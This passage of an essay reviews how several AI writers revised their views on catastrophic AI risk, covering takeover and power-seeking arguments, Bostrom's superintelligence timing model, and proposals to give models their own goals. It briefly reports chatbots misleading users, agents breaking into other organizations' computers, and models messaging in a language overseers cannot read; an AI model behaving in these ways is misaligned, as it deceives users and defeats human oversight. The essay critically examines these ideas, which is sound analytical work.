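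Her answer on capability has therefore become less confident, though she has not replaced "many decades, if not centuries" with another estimate. Her answer on the remedy has clearly changed. In 2023 she asked for openness, independent testing and research, and by 2025 she wanted limits on how autonomous AI systems may be. She now also sees agents that misbehave without wanting anything as a source of serious harm, but she hasn't described how they might cause a catastrophe. Nothing in these later pieces suggests that she thinks extinction is more likely than she did in 2019.

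Her calm is therefore less well supported than it was then. She is no longer so sure that general AI is far away. She used to expect that a truly intelligent machine would have the common sense to restrain itself, but the chatbots she described in her own column could tell what people wanted to hear and misled them anyway.

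## Terrence Sejnowski and Jerry Kaplan: astonished by the machines, still optimistic

Terrence Sejnowski and Jerry Kaplan both wrote guides before ChatGPT and dismissed the fear that machines would take over. Language models then astonished them, but in 2024 each published a second guide that was about as hopeful as the first. Kaplan centered his case that year on the argument that AI systems don't want anything, which Melanie Mitchell had also once found reassuring but had stopped relying on by 2025. Sejnowski is no less optimistic, though he has proposed that engineers give language models goals of their own.

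### A grain of rice

Sejnowski helped invent the technology he writes about. In 1985 he, Geoffrey Hinton and David Ackley published a learning method for networks with several layers. Soon afterward he and Charles Rosenberg built NETtalk, a network of a few hundred units that learned to pronounce written English. English spelling is so irregular that linguists had filled books with rules and exceptions. NETtalk babbled at first, then learned both from examples. *The Deep Learning Revolution* (2018) describes how learning from examples beat the older approach, in which programmers wrote out logical rules.

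The book's publicity called Sejnowski "cautiously optimistic", a phrase that appears at the top of Technica Curiosa's *Terry Sejnowski on the Future of Machine Learning* (2018). In *Why data is the new oil* (Sejnowski, 2018), adapted from the book, he wrote that computers could recognize objects about as well as most adults, and that some cars drove themselves more safely than the average sixteen-year-old. That October, in *AI will make you smarter. Here's how* (Sejnowski, 2018), he wrote, "Neither utopia nor doomsday is likely." He called people who worried that AI might make human beings obsolete "fearmongers". In an interview excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, he argued that hype about killer AI made people overlook more exciting possibilities.

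He gave few reasons for thinking doomsday unlikely. He observed that people are bad at imagining the future, which is true but is equally a reason to doubt optimists. He described the technology as adding to human abilities, like the phone that had translated a friend's English into Chinese for a taxi driver. His most specific reason was that machines had a long way to go. The largest network of 2018 was only as powerful as a piece of human cortex the size of a grain of rice, and nobody knew how the brain coordinates its larger regions.

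None of this was an argument that a machine as intelligent as a person would be safe. Sejnowski even expected that autonomous systems might one day become as complex as animals and join "the myriad living creatures on our planet". He was calm because he thought human-level machines were far off, as Hinton once had, so rapid progress should have given him more reason to worry than it gave Walsh.

### The alien and the mirror

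AI progress had already surprised Sejnowski by July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release. He wrote in *Large Language models and the reverse turing test* (2022) that a threshold had been crossed, "as if a space alien suddenly appeared" and could talk to people in an eerily human way. Mitchell has quoted the remark, and the Salk Institute brought the paper to a wider public in *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* (2023).

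His alien was a visitor whose intelligence nobody knew how to judge, not an invader. Language models were clearly not human, and they were better than any human at extracting information from the world's text. He rejected the common complaint that they only parrot what they have read. A model trains on far more text than it could memorize, so it has to form some internal representation, which allows it to answer questions it has never seen. He compared this with the game of Go, which has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions. AlphaGo saw only about 10<sup>10</sup> of them while playing against itself, but it still learned to beat the world champion because the positions in real games have a structure that a network can learn.

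He was puzzled that three people had interviewed such systems and reached incompatible conclusions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research, found that Google's LaMDA model understood social concepts and could reason about what others were thinking. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at the same company, decided that LaMDA was sentient and deserved the status of a person, and Google fired him after he told the *Washington Post*. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who had supervised Mitchell, talked to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called it clueless.

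Sejnowski repeated Hofstadter's experiment. He asked GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and it answered 1978. Then he began the conversation by telling GPT-3 to reply "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions, and it did. After a slightly longer instruction it also gave reasons, such as that nobody can count the angels on a pin because angels don't take up space. Lemoine had steered LaMDA in the opposite direction by first telling it that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient.

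From this Sejnowski drew what he called the mirror hypothesis, that a chatbot may reflect the beliefs and intelligence of whoever is talking to it. A clever interviewer would find it clever, and a believer in machine consciousness would find it conscious. He called this a reverse Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In Sejnowski's version, the machine's answers reveal something about the interrogator. To check the idea, he proposed having people rate the intelligence of both the interviewers and the model's answers to see whether the two ratings rise together.

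That test couldn't settle much. A good journalist gets better answers from a Nobel laureate than a bad one does, and nobody infers that the laureate is a mirror. Sejnowski's own results are consistent with GPT-3 being capable but needing good questions. His added sentence told GPT-3 what to do with nonsense, but not which questions were nonsensical. He also had it summarize, for a second-grader, the technical abstract of a paper on synapses that he had co-written. The summary missed some subtleties, but he admitted that he couldn't have written one as good, which is hard to explain if GPT-3 was only reflecting him.

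Still, the mirror idea makes it less alarming when a chatbot declares its love for a journalist or its fear of death, since the chatbot may be following the other speaker's lead, much as Walsh told his audience in Sydney. The idea explains much less about an AI agent that works for hours between instructions, because the agent has no interviewer to reflect for most of that time.

The idea also gives some reasons to worry about misuse. Sejnowski warned that a model will deepen any passionate view its user holds. He compared it to the Mirror of Erised in the Harry Potter novels, which shows people what they most desire and has led some to waste away in front of it. A model would also encourage someone with a murderous grievance, and a swindler could use one that passes for a person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) treats Turing's game as a measure of whether a system can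 stand in for a real person without the other party noticing, and finds that language models now can.

### Giving the models an agenda

Sejnowski's plans for language models matter more to catastrophic risk than his comparison of them to a mirror. In the 2022 paper, he wrote that models "need to be aligned with human values", and he compared the extra training that steers them away from offensive answers with the guidance children get from their parents. But he also outlined seven brain-inspired improvements that would lead to what he called artificial general autonomy. The first addresses the fact that current models "do not have their own agendas", which he regarded as a shortcoming.

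His remedy was to add goals and motivation. The basal ganglia, a group of structures in the brain, help choose the next action by learning which actions lead to rewards. A language model already feeds each word it produces back into its input to choose the next word. Sejnowski suggested inserting a similar reward system into that loop. He noted that brain areas essential for survival, including those that regulate energy and sleep, also interact with the basal ganglia.

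Walsh in 2019, Mitchell in 2023 and Kaplan in 2024 all reassured readers that machines lack desires. In his road map, Sejnowski presented this lack as temporary and hoped engineers would end it, because he thinks building machines with desires will teach people about their own brains. Yet a machine whose motives are modeled on an animal's need to survive is close to what people who fear a takeover have in mind, and his call for alignment becomes far more important if anyone builds one.

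He still thought general intelligence was far off, but he had changed how he measured the distance. Language models now had hundreds of billions of connections, about as many as lie under one square centimeter of human cortex. The whole cortex covers about 1,200 square centimeters, so the number of connections would have to double only about ten times to close the gap. He expected computing power to match the brain's "at some point in the not-too-distant future", though he thought autonomy would need much more than size.

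Hinton made nearly the same comparison less than a year later and became frightened. Sejnowski thought the models of the day were primitive and had a long way to go, and compared them with the Wright brothers' first airplane.

### Atomic bombs and the case for going on

Sejnowski (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Future of AI*, gave superintelligence and regulation a chapter each. The day before the book came out, Built In published an extract, *Could AI Achieve Superintelligence?* (2024), that touches on both subjects. It opens with his remark that some of the people most worried about superintelligent AI also deny that language models are intelligent. That doesn't describe the best-known worriers. Hinton thinks the models are intelligent, and Marcus, who doesn't, has never been very afraid of superintelligence.

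Sejnowski then cites a comparison in *The Economist* between 15 AI experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events such as elections and wars. The experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe or extinction from AI were almost ten times as high as the superforecasters', and the experts didn't lower them after learning what the superforecasters thought. Similar gaps appeared for nuclear war and outbreaks of disease. Sejnowski doesn't explain the difference, but he points out that nobody has data on superintelligence, so both groups were reporting what they already believed, as people do when they argue about extraterrestrial life.

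This is a good reason to distrust any precise figure, but not to favor the lower one. If the experts say 3 percent and the superforecasters say 0.3 percent, a reader who trusts both groups equally should settle on 1.65 percent, which is still more than half the experts' estimate.

Sejnowski thinks it is probably a good idea to imagine the worst that superintelligence could do and to prepare contingency plans. He recommends caution without alarm. In 2018 he had called people who imagined such outcomes fearmongers.

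He argues mainly from earlier technologies. Twentieth-century physicists discovered relativity and quantum mechanics, on which much of the modern world depends, but the same physics produced atomic bombs "of Promethean destructive power". He expects AI to have a dark side too. He quotes the Oppenheimer remark about "technically sweet" problems that Hinton used to paraphrase, and recalls that Oppenheimer later opposed further work on nuclear weapons. The internet's architects hoped for a purer democracy, but the internet also brought fake news and echo chambers. Because people found a way to control nuclear weapons and are adapting to the internet, he concludes that they "should be able to live with AI".

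The best argument for this case is that stopping AI would also do harm. Sejnowski complains that discussion has concentrated on evil uses of superintelligence, when it could also improve health and wealth and prevent catastrophes caused by people. If AI helped to end a pandemic that would have killed fifty million people, halting AI would have let those people die. Any fair estimate of the danger has to subtract the disasters that AI would avert. People who foresaw only harm from a new technology have often been wrong, partly because nobody can predict how societies will respond to it.

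The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, however, because only survivors can write about how well things turned out. If the chance of a full-scale nuclear war had been 1 in 200 every year, the world would still have had about a two in three chance of avoiding one for eighty years. So eighty years of survival can't show that the danger was small, and Sejnowski himself reports that experts on nuclear weapons remain more pessimistic than the superforecasters. Governments also controlled those weapons, through treaties, inspections and guarded stocks of uranium, because enough people were frightened, so the example is better support for strict regulation than for optimism.

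A bomb also differs in kind from an AI with its own agenda, because a bomb cannot act on its own. The writer Scott Alexander, quoted in Works in Progress' *AI from Superintelligence to ChatGPT* (2022), granted that people have always misused technology but said that "technology misusing itself is a novel problem". Sejnowski's precedents show how people cope with human misuse, but if he or others succeed in giving models their own agendas, people will need a separate way to deal with misuse by the models themselves.

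He is clearest about the regulation he opposes. He sees no need for a moratorium, since many people are already thinking through the dangers and nobody predicts an evil superintelligence within six months. That misreads the pause letter, whose signatories wanted six months to write safety rules and didn't forecast a disaster in that time. His more serious objection is that if researchers in the West stopped, those elsewhere would carry on. He notes that AI has already beaten the best human fighter pilots in dogfights, and he expects pilots in the next global conflict to fly with swarms of autonomous drones, which they will direct through language models. A country that expects such a war has a strong motive to keep up. But the same rivalry gives every country a motive to rush its safety checks, and nuclear powers faced with that problem negotiated limits.

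He ends by advising readers to "move forward optimistically, expect surprises and prepare for unintended consequences". Since 2018 he has changed his proposed remedy slightly, adding contingency plans for superintelligence, and he now gives more weight to AI in war and to unforeseen harms. Judging by his tone, he still considers doomsday unlikely, but he has never given a probability, and it is unclear from the extract which rules he would accept instead of a moratorium.

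The descriptions of two recorded conversations don't settle it either. Skeptic's *From ChatGPT to AGI*, a podcast from the month the book appeared, lists among its topics the idea that there is no single "singularity" because people have already lived through many. This repeats the argument from earlier technologies, and it works only if "singularity" is defined loosely, because inventions like the printing press changed the world without designing better versions of themselves. The blurb for Closer To Truth's *Terrence Sejnowski on AI*, an undated video, mentions "the dangers we must confront" without naming any. He doesn't seem to have published a revised verdict in 2025 or 2026.

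### Kaplan's kitchen

Kaplan has left a much clearer record. He took one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and co-founded several companies (Lehmann, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, 2026). One of them, Teknowledge, sold expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. That may be why he used to describe AI as ordinary engineering with a frightening name. When he presented *Humans Need Not Apply* in January 2016, he said that machines aren't intelligent but their programmers are (Carnegie Council, *Humans Need Not Apply*, 2016).

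That November he gave a second talk, on *Artificial Intelligence: What Everyone Needs to Know*. In Carnegie Council's transcript (2016), he called the question of whether robots will rise up "stupid" and complained that it took attention away from real problems. He thought people wouldn't have worried if the field had a duller name, such as symbolic systems. When his host mentioned the warnings of Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, he answered that they were clever but this wasn't their specialty.

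Michael Kaufman, an audience member, pointed out that this didn't explain why superintelligence was no threat, and asked for reasons. Kaplan's reply was the core of his early case. Computers had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, then won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, then driven cars, then beaten a leading Go player. Engineers had solved each problem in a different way, so the series only looked like steady progress toward a general intelligence. Kaplan compared AI to a kitchen full of gadgets. Someone who saw only the meals might imagine a brilliant mechanical chef inside, when there was just a blender, an oven and so on. He thought AGI resembled the medieval project of turning lead into gold, and he saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI was on a path to superintelligence.

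When Kaufman pressed him about the next 80 or 100 years, Kaplan conceded that he had no idea what would happen. He said only that a general machine would require "something very different than what we're doing today", and that working on current methods was like climbing a tree to reach the Moon. His reassurance was therefore about what current machines could do, and it held only if nobody found a different method.

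He did take the control of machines seriously as an engineering problem. He thought the greatest challenge for AI over the next 10 to 20 years would be making systems respect ordinary social conventions. His examples were small, such as a self-driving car grabbing a parking space that someone was waiting for, or delivery robots crowding people off the sidewalk. Ticket scalpers already used programs to cut in line, and people put up with it only because they couldn't see it. He also imagined a cute robot that begged for money in Times Square and collected it all day, but was really a vending machine.

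Kaplan dismissed the hardest example too quickly. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills members of its crew because it considers the mission so important. Kaplan found the premise laughable and asked how hard it could be for an engineer to build in the rule that killing people is not a good idea. Yet he also said that AI researchers were working on this very problem of making a machine pursue a goal within human conventions. A programmer can write such a rule into an expert system, but developers train a language model on examples and can't insert a line that it will always obey. Kaplan's solution is therefore harder to apply to the technology he welcomed in 2024.

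### A different kind of machine, with the same verdict

Kaplan's *Generative Artificial Intelligence: What Everyone Needs to Know* came out in February 2024. He told Publishers Weekly that earlier systems had been tuned for particular tasks, such as recognizing cats or steering a car, but that generative AI was "much more general". One system could draft a college essay, write a sonnet, explain how to change a tire, plan a Thanksgiving dinner and diagnose a disease. Huawei's interview with him about the book is titled *This is gonna change everything*, after his own words.

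His view of AI's capabilities clearly changed. In 2016 he denied that engineers were building ever more general technologies. In 2024 he wanted people to get used to sharing the world with "highly intelligent and perceptive machines", and he compared the adjustment to learning from Copernicus that the Earth isn't the center of the universe. He said he was looking forward to it. Kirkus Reviews' *Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that he expects the systems to become more autonomous and to learn directly from experience, and that he ranks the technology with the wheel, the printing press and penicillin.

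Kaplan can only partly defend his old forecast by saying that he had allowed for a very different method. In his 2016 talk, he described neural networks that find patterns in huge collections of data and said they were already the dominant approach. Language models needed a new design and far more data and computing power, but they came from that same approach, which he had likened to climbing a tree to reach the Moon. It is unclear whether he now expects machines to surpass people at everything. The Commonwealth Club's *Jerry Kaplan*, the announcement of a talk in March 2024, leaves open whether people are a stepping stone to a new form of nonbiological life or are just getting better at making useful gadgets.

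He also warned of graver misuse than he had in 2016, when he talked about theft over the internet, fake accounts that spread misinformation, and cameras that let a government find anyone in a crowd. Now he said that authoritarians could use AI to suppress dissent, that criminals could cheat people on an unprecedented scale, and that "frightening new weapons will change the nature of war". He and his wife had agreed on a safe word so that a cloned voice couldn't trick either of them into giving away a bank code. The weapons could plausibly lead to catastrophe, though he doesn't say how many people they might kill. The work under way on protocols to reduce the risks encouraged him.

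He was as dismissive of runaway machines as before, but his main reason had changed. He said generative AI systems can show empathy or lie to cover up a mistake, but have no thoughts, feelings or desires of their own. "There is no 'they,' so 'they' are not coming for 'us.'" In 2016 he had mostly argued that general machines weren't on the way. Once a fairly general machine had arrived, he argued instead that it wouldn't want anything. The claim wasn't new, since he had said in 2016 that machines only pretend to feel, but his verdict now depended on it almost entirely.

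His argument about jobs has been steadier. In 1800 about 90 percent of Americans worked in agriculture, and by 2016 only 2 percent did. Over the same period, by his figures, average household income rose from about $1,000 to $50,000 in today's money, and richer people wanted new goods and services, which created new work. But he added that if modern farm machinery had appeared overnight in 1800, nearly everyone would have lost their work at once, and that labor markets adapt only when change takes time. He also expected radiology to become obsolete soon, the same mistake Hinton made in 2016.

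In the 2024 book he calls AI a tool that enhances careers, but he also says that software engineering "as it’s practiced today, is dead", because programs will cost almost nothing and everyone will be a programmer. By his own reasoning, the effect on workers depends on how fast such changes come. In 2026, according to Lehmann, he added that AI will make human craft more valuable, which may be true of handmade furniture but doesn't help programmers much.

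Kaplan has always preferred legal remedies. In 2016 he compared robots to dogs, whose owners are responsible in some circumstances, but not all, when the dog kills. He thought the law might end up treating some robots as legal persons, as it treats companies, so that a robot lawyer would have to pass the bar exam and could lose its license for misconduct. Ten years later he still recommended attention to product liability. Liability is a good way to make companies careful about harms they can pay for. But no company could pay for a pandemic, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue, so liability gives little protection against catastrophic risks.

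Lehmann interviewed Kaplan in October 2026, in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's warning. Kaplan called the public debate a "clown show" and described the fear that AI systems will come alive, realize that people exploit them and wipe out humanity as "complete and absolute nonsense". He again drew a comparison with dogs, likening chatbots to one that can bark but can't bite, and said AI agents were another matter. He wanted people to focus on near and obvious risks, above all cybersecurity. He and Lehmann discussed how some AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers that summer, but Kaplan did not soften his verdict on extinction.

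The distinction between chatbots and agents unsettled Walsh and led him to take extinction more seriously, while Kaplan used it to separate real risks from imaginary ones. Kaplan also argues against a weak version of the takeover story, in which the machine becomes conscious and resents its treatment. Many of the people he is arguing with don't believe that a machine would need to do either. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, reviews the power-seeking argument that Mitchell had explained as instrumental convergence. That argument doesn't assume resentment, though some of the assumptions it does make are disputed.

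### Should the surprise have shaken them?

Eight days after ChatGPT came out, Works in Progress published its article, which argued that breakthroughs were forcing skeptics to admit they were wrong and that people should take the risks seriously too. Stated that simply, the inference is bad, because someone who underestimated what AI could do hasn't necessarily underestimated its dangers. But there is a better argument behind it, and it applies to Kaplan with some force.

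Suppose that in 2016 an engineer is 90 percent sure that AI is a collection of separate tools, and gives a 10 percent chance to the rival view that it is turning into a general intelligence. He thinks a general-purpose machine has a 5 percent chance of appearing within eight years if the first view is right, and a 50 percent chance if the second is. If the machine appears in that time, his confidence in the first view should fall from 90 percent to about 47 percent. If he puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 percent on the first view and 10 percent on the second, his overall estimate should rise from about 1.1 percent to 5.3 percent. The machine's arrival isn't direct evidence of danger, but it should make him less confident in the theory that led him to think the risk was low.

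Kaplan can escape this objection only if the risk is about equally low on both views. His claim that machines want nothing would make it so, because a general machine without desires would be as harmless, in that respect, as a set of separate tools. He never presents the claim as a reply to this objection. Its weakness is that he holds it with the same certainty he once had about his view of AI as a toolbox. In 2016 he said that worrying about superintelligence made less sense than worrying about aliens, since aliens might at least land at any minute. He has since changed his mind about how general machines can be, which gives him a reason to be less certain now.

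Sejnowski is harder to accuse of overconfidence because he admits what he doesn't know. He told the San Diego Business Journal that chatbots were "terra incognita" and "a scientific mystery of the first order". He said people had got off the ground with language models but had a long way to go before they could really control the airplane. He expects more surprises and wants to keep making corrections in response. In 2022, he had written that early flight control was flawed and that engineers gradually refined it through crashes.

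That accurately describes how aviation became safe, and probably how companies will deal with most of AI's faults, from invented facts to biased hiring programs. This approach works only if each accident is small enough to leave other people able to study it. Sejnowski gives good reasons to think that many AI accidents will be that small, but no reason to think that all of them will be.

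## Three further cases: Douglas Hofstadter, Michael Wooldridge and Nick Bostrom

None of the five main authors reacted like Hinton, whose surprise at the machines turned directly into fear. That may be an accident of who they are, since the sample is small and all five had played down the danger before 2022, which left them little room to become calmer. Three other well-known authors widen the comparison. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted for decades that machines would think any time soon. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, published a reassuring guide in 2020. The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped to start the alarm, so he had the most room to become calmer.

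### Hofstadter: afraid in private, then in public

Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) won a Pulitzer Prize and drew many people into AI research. In it he tried to explain how a self can arise from lifeless matter. The logician Kurt Gödel had written a proof in which statements about numbers refer to themselves, and Hofstadter thought a brain becomes an "I" in a similar way, by representing itself. He never doubted that a machine could do this in principle, but he expected it to take hundreds of years. When language models appeared, he scorned them and called GPT-3 clueless. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*, his criticisms circulated widely because many people trusted him as an authority.

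In a podcast interview in late June 2023, Amy Jo Kim's *Doug Hofstadter* (2023), Hofstadter said his whole system of beliefs was collapsing. In the 1960s he had written a program that put random words into grammatical patterns. Its sentences meant nothing, because its words didn't track anything in the world. He came to believe that symbols have meaning when they correspond to real things consistently over a long time. ChatGPT's words mostly met that condition, so he felt he had to grant it meaning, and therefore ideas, thinking and some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down the slope the systems were.

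He had recently seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, although *n* = 1 gives 4. But he thought such nonsense was becoming rarer.

Hofstadter told Kim that part of him expected machines to overtake people within five years, part of him expected it within 20, and part of him had no idea. He found it "certainly conceivable" that they would destroy humanity. Even if they didn't, he thought people would become a very small phenomenon compared with machines they could understand no better than cockroaches understand people. He might have accepted this over several centuries, but not over a few years. He gave no probability and did not describe how the machines might kill anyone. Still, he spoke of people handing the baton to their successors, and a permanent handover would be an existential catastrophe.

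Hofstadter was especially shaken that a language model could produce anything deep when signals in its network pass in only one direction. He would never have believed this possible, since his own theory of the mind depended on loops. He concluded that the mind might be less complex than he had imagined. He may have given up too much, because the words a model feeds back into its input make a loop around the network, even though there is none inside it. The model's success therefore refutes his estimate of how long people would take to build something that talks sensibly, but not the idea that thinking needs loops.

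An essay he published in *The Atlantic* that July sounds very different. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023), he called it a deep mistake to treat systems that know the world only through text as perfectly reliable authorities. He wrote that if enough people made that mistake, it would undermine the nature of truth, on which all of human society rests. This fear is closer to Walsh's in *Faking It* than to Hinton's. The two statements are consistent, since a machine can think and still be unreliable, but a reader of the essay alone would not have guessed that he expected machines to surpass people.

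Most readers would not have known how old his fear was, either. Mitchell's 2019 guide opens with a meeting at Google in May 2014, where Hofstadter told about 20 engineers that he was terrified. His doubts had begun with chess. In 1979 he had predicted that only a program with general intelligence could beat every human player, but then Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov. He later encountered EMI, a program that composed in the style of Chopin. At a leading music school, he had a pianist play one of EMI's mazurkas and a little-known one by Chopin, and many of the faculty thought EMI's was the real Chopin.

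Mitchell, who was in the room, thought Hofstadter feared that intelligence and creativity would turn out to be a "bag of tricks", so that a small chip could do what Chopin did. She didn't think he was afraid of malicious or overly clever machines. The "bag of tricks" worry was a large part of his fear, but he also told her that people might be "superseded" and become "relics", and that he didn't want his children "left in the dust". In 2023 he used that last phrase about the entire human race.

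The change was much less sudden than the interview made it look. In 2014 he feared something he strongly doubted would happen soon, and by 2023 he expected it. His view of what AI could do changed a great deal, and as it did he came to think disaster more likely, much as Hinton did. He offered no remedy. When Kim asked what earlier invention had frightened so many clever people, he said fire. When she asked what people could learn from it, he said caution, and added that they might already have set the forest alight.

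### Wooldridge: a large accident, but no takeover

Wooldridge has spent more than 30 years in AI research, much of it on systems in which several programs work together or compete. One chapter of his guide is titled "The Singularity Is Bullshit". The website for Wooldridge's *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020) describes sentient machines and robot takeovers as "unlikely prospects" that distract people from biased algorithms and fake news. According to a short review, *Michael Wooldridge* (2021), his main reason is that people who expect a singularity extrapolate from the rapid improvement of computer hardware, but AI is held back by software, which improves much more slowly.

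This was a reasonable reply to anyone who thought that faster chips would automatically be cleverer, but language models have made it much weaker. Their developers don't have to program each new ability by hand, because a network trained on more text with more computing power acquires many abilities by itself. Better hardware has therefore produced better software, which Wooldridge had argued would not happen quickly.

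According to Physics World, he also thought that only a machine able to understand other people's beliefs and desires could truly pass the Turing test, and that such a machine might remain a fantasy for many years. Language models passed a version of the test by 2025, so either they have something like that understanding or the test doesn't require it.

Wooldridge admitted that language models had surprised him. In Evans' *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?* (2023), he compared them to "weird things beamed down to Earth" and said they had made possible things that had been matters for philosophers three years earlier. They had affected all ten research groups in his department, and some groups were closing projects that had become pointless. But he did not come to fear an AI takeover. He said that anyone who looked at how ChatGPT works would see that it wasn't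 going to crawl out of the computer, and that nobody had ever given him a plausible scenario for an existential risk. In remarks to Fox News, carried in Mammoth Times' *Tech expert says 'existential' fears from AI are overblown* (2023), he said he did not dismiss such concerns, but that "it might be cleverer than us" was not a scenario.

That is a fair demand, and it left him open to persuasion. But he already had most of what Marcus had used that spring to build one. He told Evans that people would die because companies released products without proper safeguards, and imagined a teenager too embarrassed to see a doctor who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice. He also took seriously the British government's "Wild West" scenario, in which anyone can get a language model without guardrails and nobody can control its spread. His example of how bad actors might use one was election interference.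 Marcus started from the same uncontrolled tools and bad actors and concluded that they could lead to pathogens and nuclear war, and Wooldridge didn't explain why the harm should stop at misinformation.

He also hoped to reduce made-up answers by having one model write a text and another criticize it until they agreed, which could well work. But he was attracted by the idea that models might communicate in something other than human language, and he didn't mention that people who can't read those messages will find it harder to notice when something goes wrong.

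Wooldridge kept to his verdict on runaway machines in a later interview with Bi, *The First 80 years of AI, and What Comes Next*. He called the story of machines improving themselves until they escape control "deeply implausible", and complained that existential risk had crowded out more pressing subjects.

In February 2026 Wooldridge gave the Royal Society's Faraday Prize Lecture, an honor for communicating science to the public, under the title "This is not the AI we were promised". The Royal Society's announcement, *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), calls systems like ChatGPT remarkable but warns that it is easy to be dazzled into thinking that truly intelligent machines have arrived. Three weeks later RNZ (2026), New Zealand's public broadcaster, interviewed him about a graver warning. He now thought that intense commercial pressure could lead to a major AI disaster that might derail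 the industry.

He warns that this could happen but gives no date. It is also hard to tell how big a disaster he has in mind, because the harm to an industry is a poor measure of the harm to people. A Concorde crash near Paris in 2000 killed 113 people, and three years later supersonic passenger travel had ended. An accident on that scale could do the same to AI and still be far too small to count as a catastrophe.

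Wooldridge has therefore changed his view a little on how AI could do serious harm. He stressed bias and fake news in 2020, deaths from unsafe products in 2023, and a single large accident in 2026. His reason, like Marcus's, is the behavior of companies. He hasn't changed his view on superintelligence, even though language models transformed his own department's research during those years.

### Bostrom: the same danger and a different way of counting

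Bostrom led Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed after 19 years (Asterisk, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*). In *Superintelligence* (2014), he asked how people could survive an intelligence explosion. According to Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On*, he argued that the first superintelligence would probably improve so fast that nobody could challenge it. Its goals might have nothing to do with human ones, and controlling it would be extremely difficult, so the default outcome was very likely doom. He wanted developers to cooperate and to be willing to slow down.

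Ten years later, in *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asked what people would do with their lives if machines could do everything for them, and compared humanity to a racing greyhound that catches the mechanical lure. When Steven Levy asked him, in *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, what had made him more optimistic, Bostrom called himself a "fretful optimist". The book itself is not evidence that his verdict changed. It starts by assuming that people have built superintelligence safely and governed it well, and an author could explore that assumption even if he thought the chance of it coming true was one in a hundred.

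His working paper of early 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is a much better test. In it, Bostrom (2026) replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure disease and aging. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient whose illness will otherwise be fatal, whereas other writers had compared it to Russian roulette.

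The simplest version of his case needs only one line of arithmetic. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that medicine after superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. Levy described him as accepting a small chance of annihilation, but this sum would justify an enormous one. It depends heavily on the cure for aging, though. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would fall to one in three.

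Bostrom then asks how long people should wait while researchers make the system safer. In his basic timing model, an initial risk *p* shrinks at a steady rate *r*, people die at a rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after it, and the best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if that comes out negative. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 5 percent, people should launch at once. If it starts at 20 percent they should wait about eight months, and if it starts at 50 percent, a little over nine years. In both of the last two cases they would launch once the risk of killing everyone had fallen to about 19 percent. At that point another year of safety work would save fewer expected years of life than ordinary deaths would cost.

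Bostrom overstates the harm of waiting by assuming that people die at a constant rate of one in 40 per year, which gives them 40 years on average. But 170,000 deaths a day amount to less than 1 percent of the world's population a year, because most people alive today will die late in life. With the actual death rate, the same formula would give a wait of about eleven years instead of eight months in the 20 percent case, and a launch at a risk of about 6 percent. His general point survives because the wait is still finite, but waiting more than a decade is a very different policy from waiting a few months.

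He adds many refinements. Giving less weight to distant years usually favors a longer wait, while expecting a much better life afterward favors a shorter one. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. The most important refinement in practice is that a pause should come just before deployment, because researchers can learn far more from a finished system than from its predecessors. A month of testing at that point should improve safety more than a month now. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". By this reasoning, the six-month pause requested in the 2023 open letter would have come too early.

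Bostrom also warns that a pause could backfire by pushing the work into military programs, becoming a permanent ban, or letting faster computers accumulate so that progress is explosive when it resumes. He prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead, but he concedes that no one knows who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. This is a serious problem for his slogan, because if all the companies hurry to the harbor together, each will have the strongest reason not to slow down just when slowing down would help most.

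### Whose lives count

All of these results rest on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts the people who might live in future generations, and this can reverse the answer. Suppose waiting 50 years would cut the risk from 20 percent to 10. By Bostrom's figures, a person alive today could expect about 1,120 more years of life from an immediate launch but only about 390 from a delayed one, mainly because most people would die before the delayed launch. On the impersonal view, a 50-year delay would matter little in a future that might last millions of years, and it would raise the chance of having that future from 80 percent to 90.

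He has known this for a long time. In 2003 he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile on the impersonal view if they made extinction less likely. *Superintelligence* had a section on the other side of the question, which concluded, according to a reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 27*, that the person-affecting perspective favors speed. The book ended by making the reduction of existential risk humanity's main moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". In 2026 he worked out at length the person-affecting view, which he had covered only briefly in 2014. In a note at the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had planned to include the impersonal analysis as well, but dropped it for length and might never write it.

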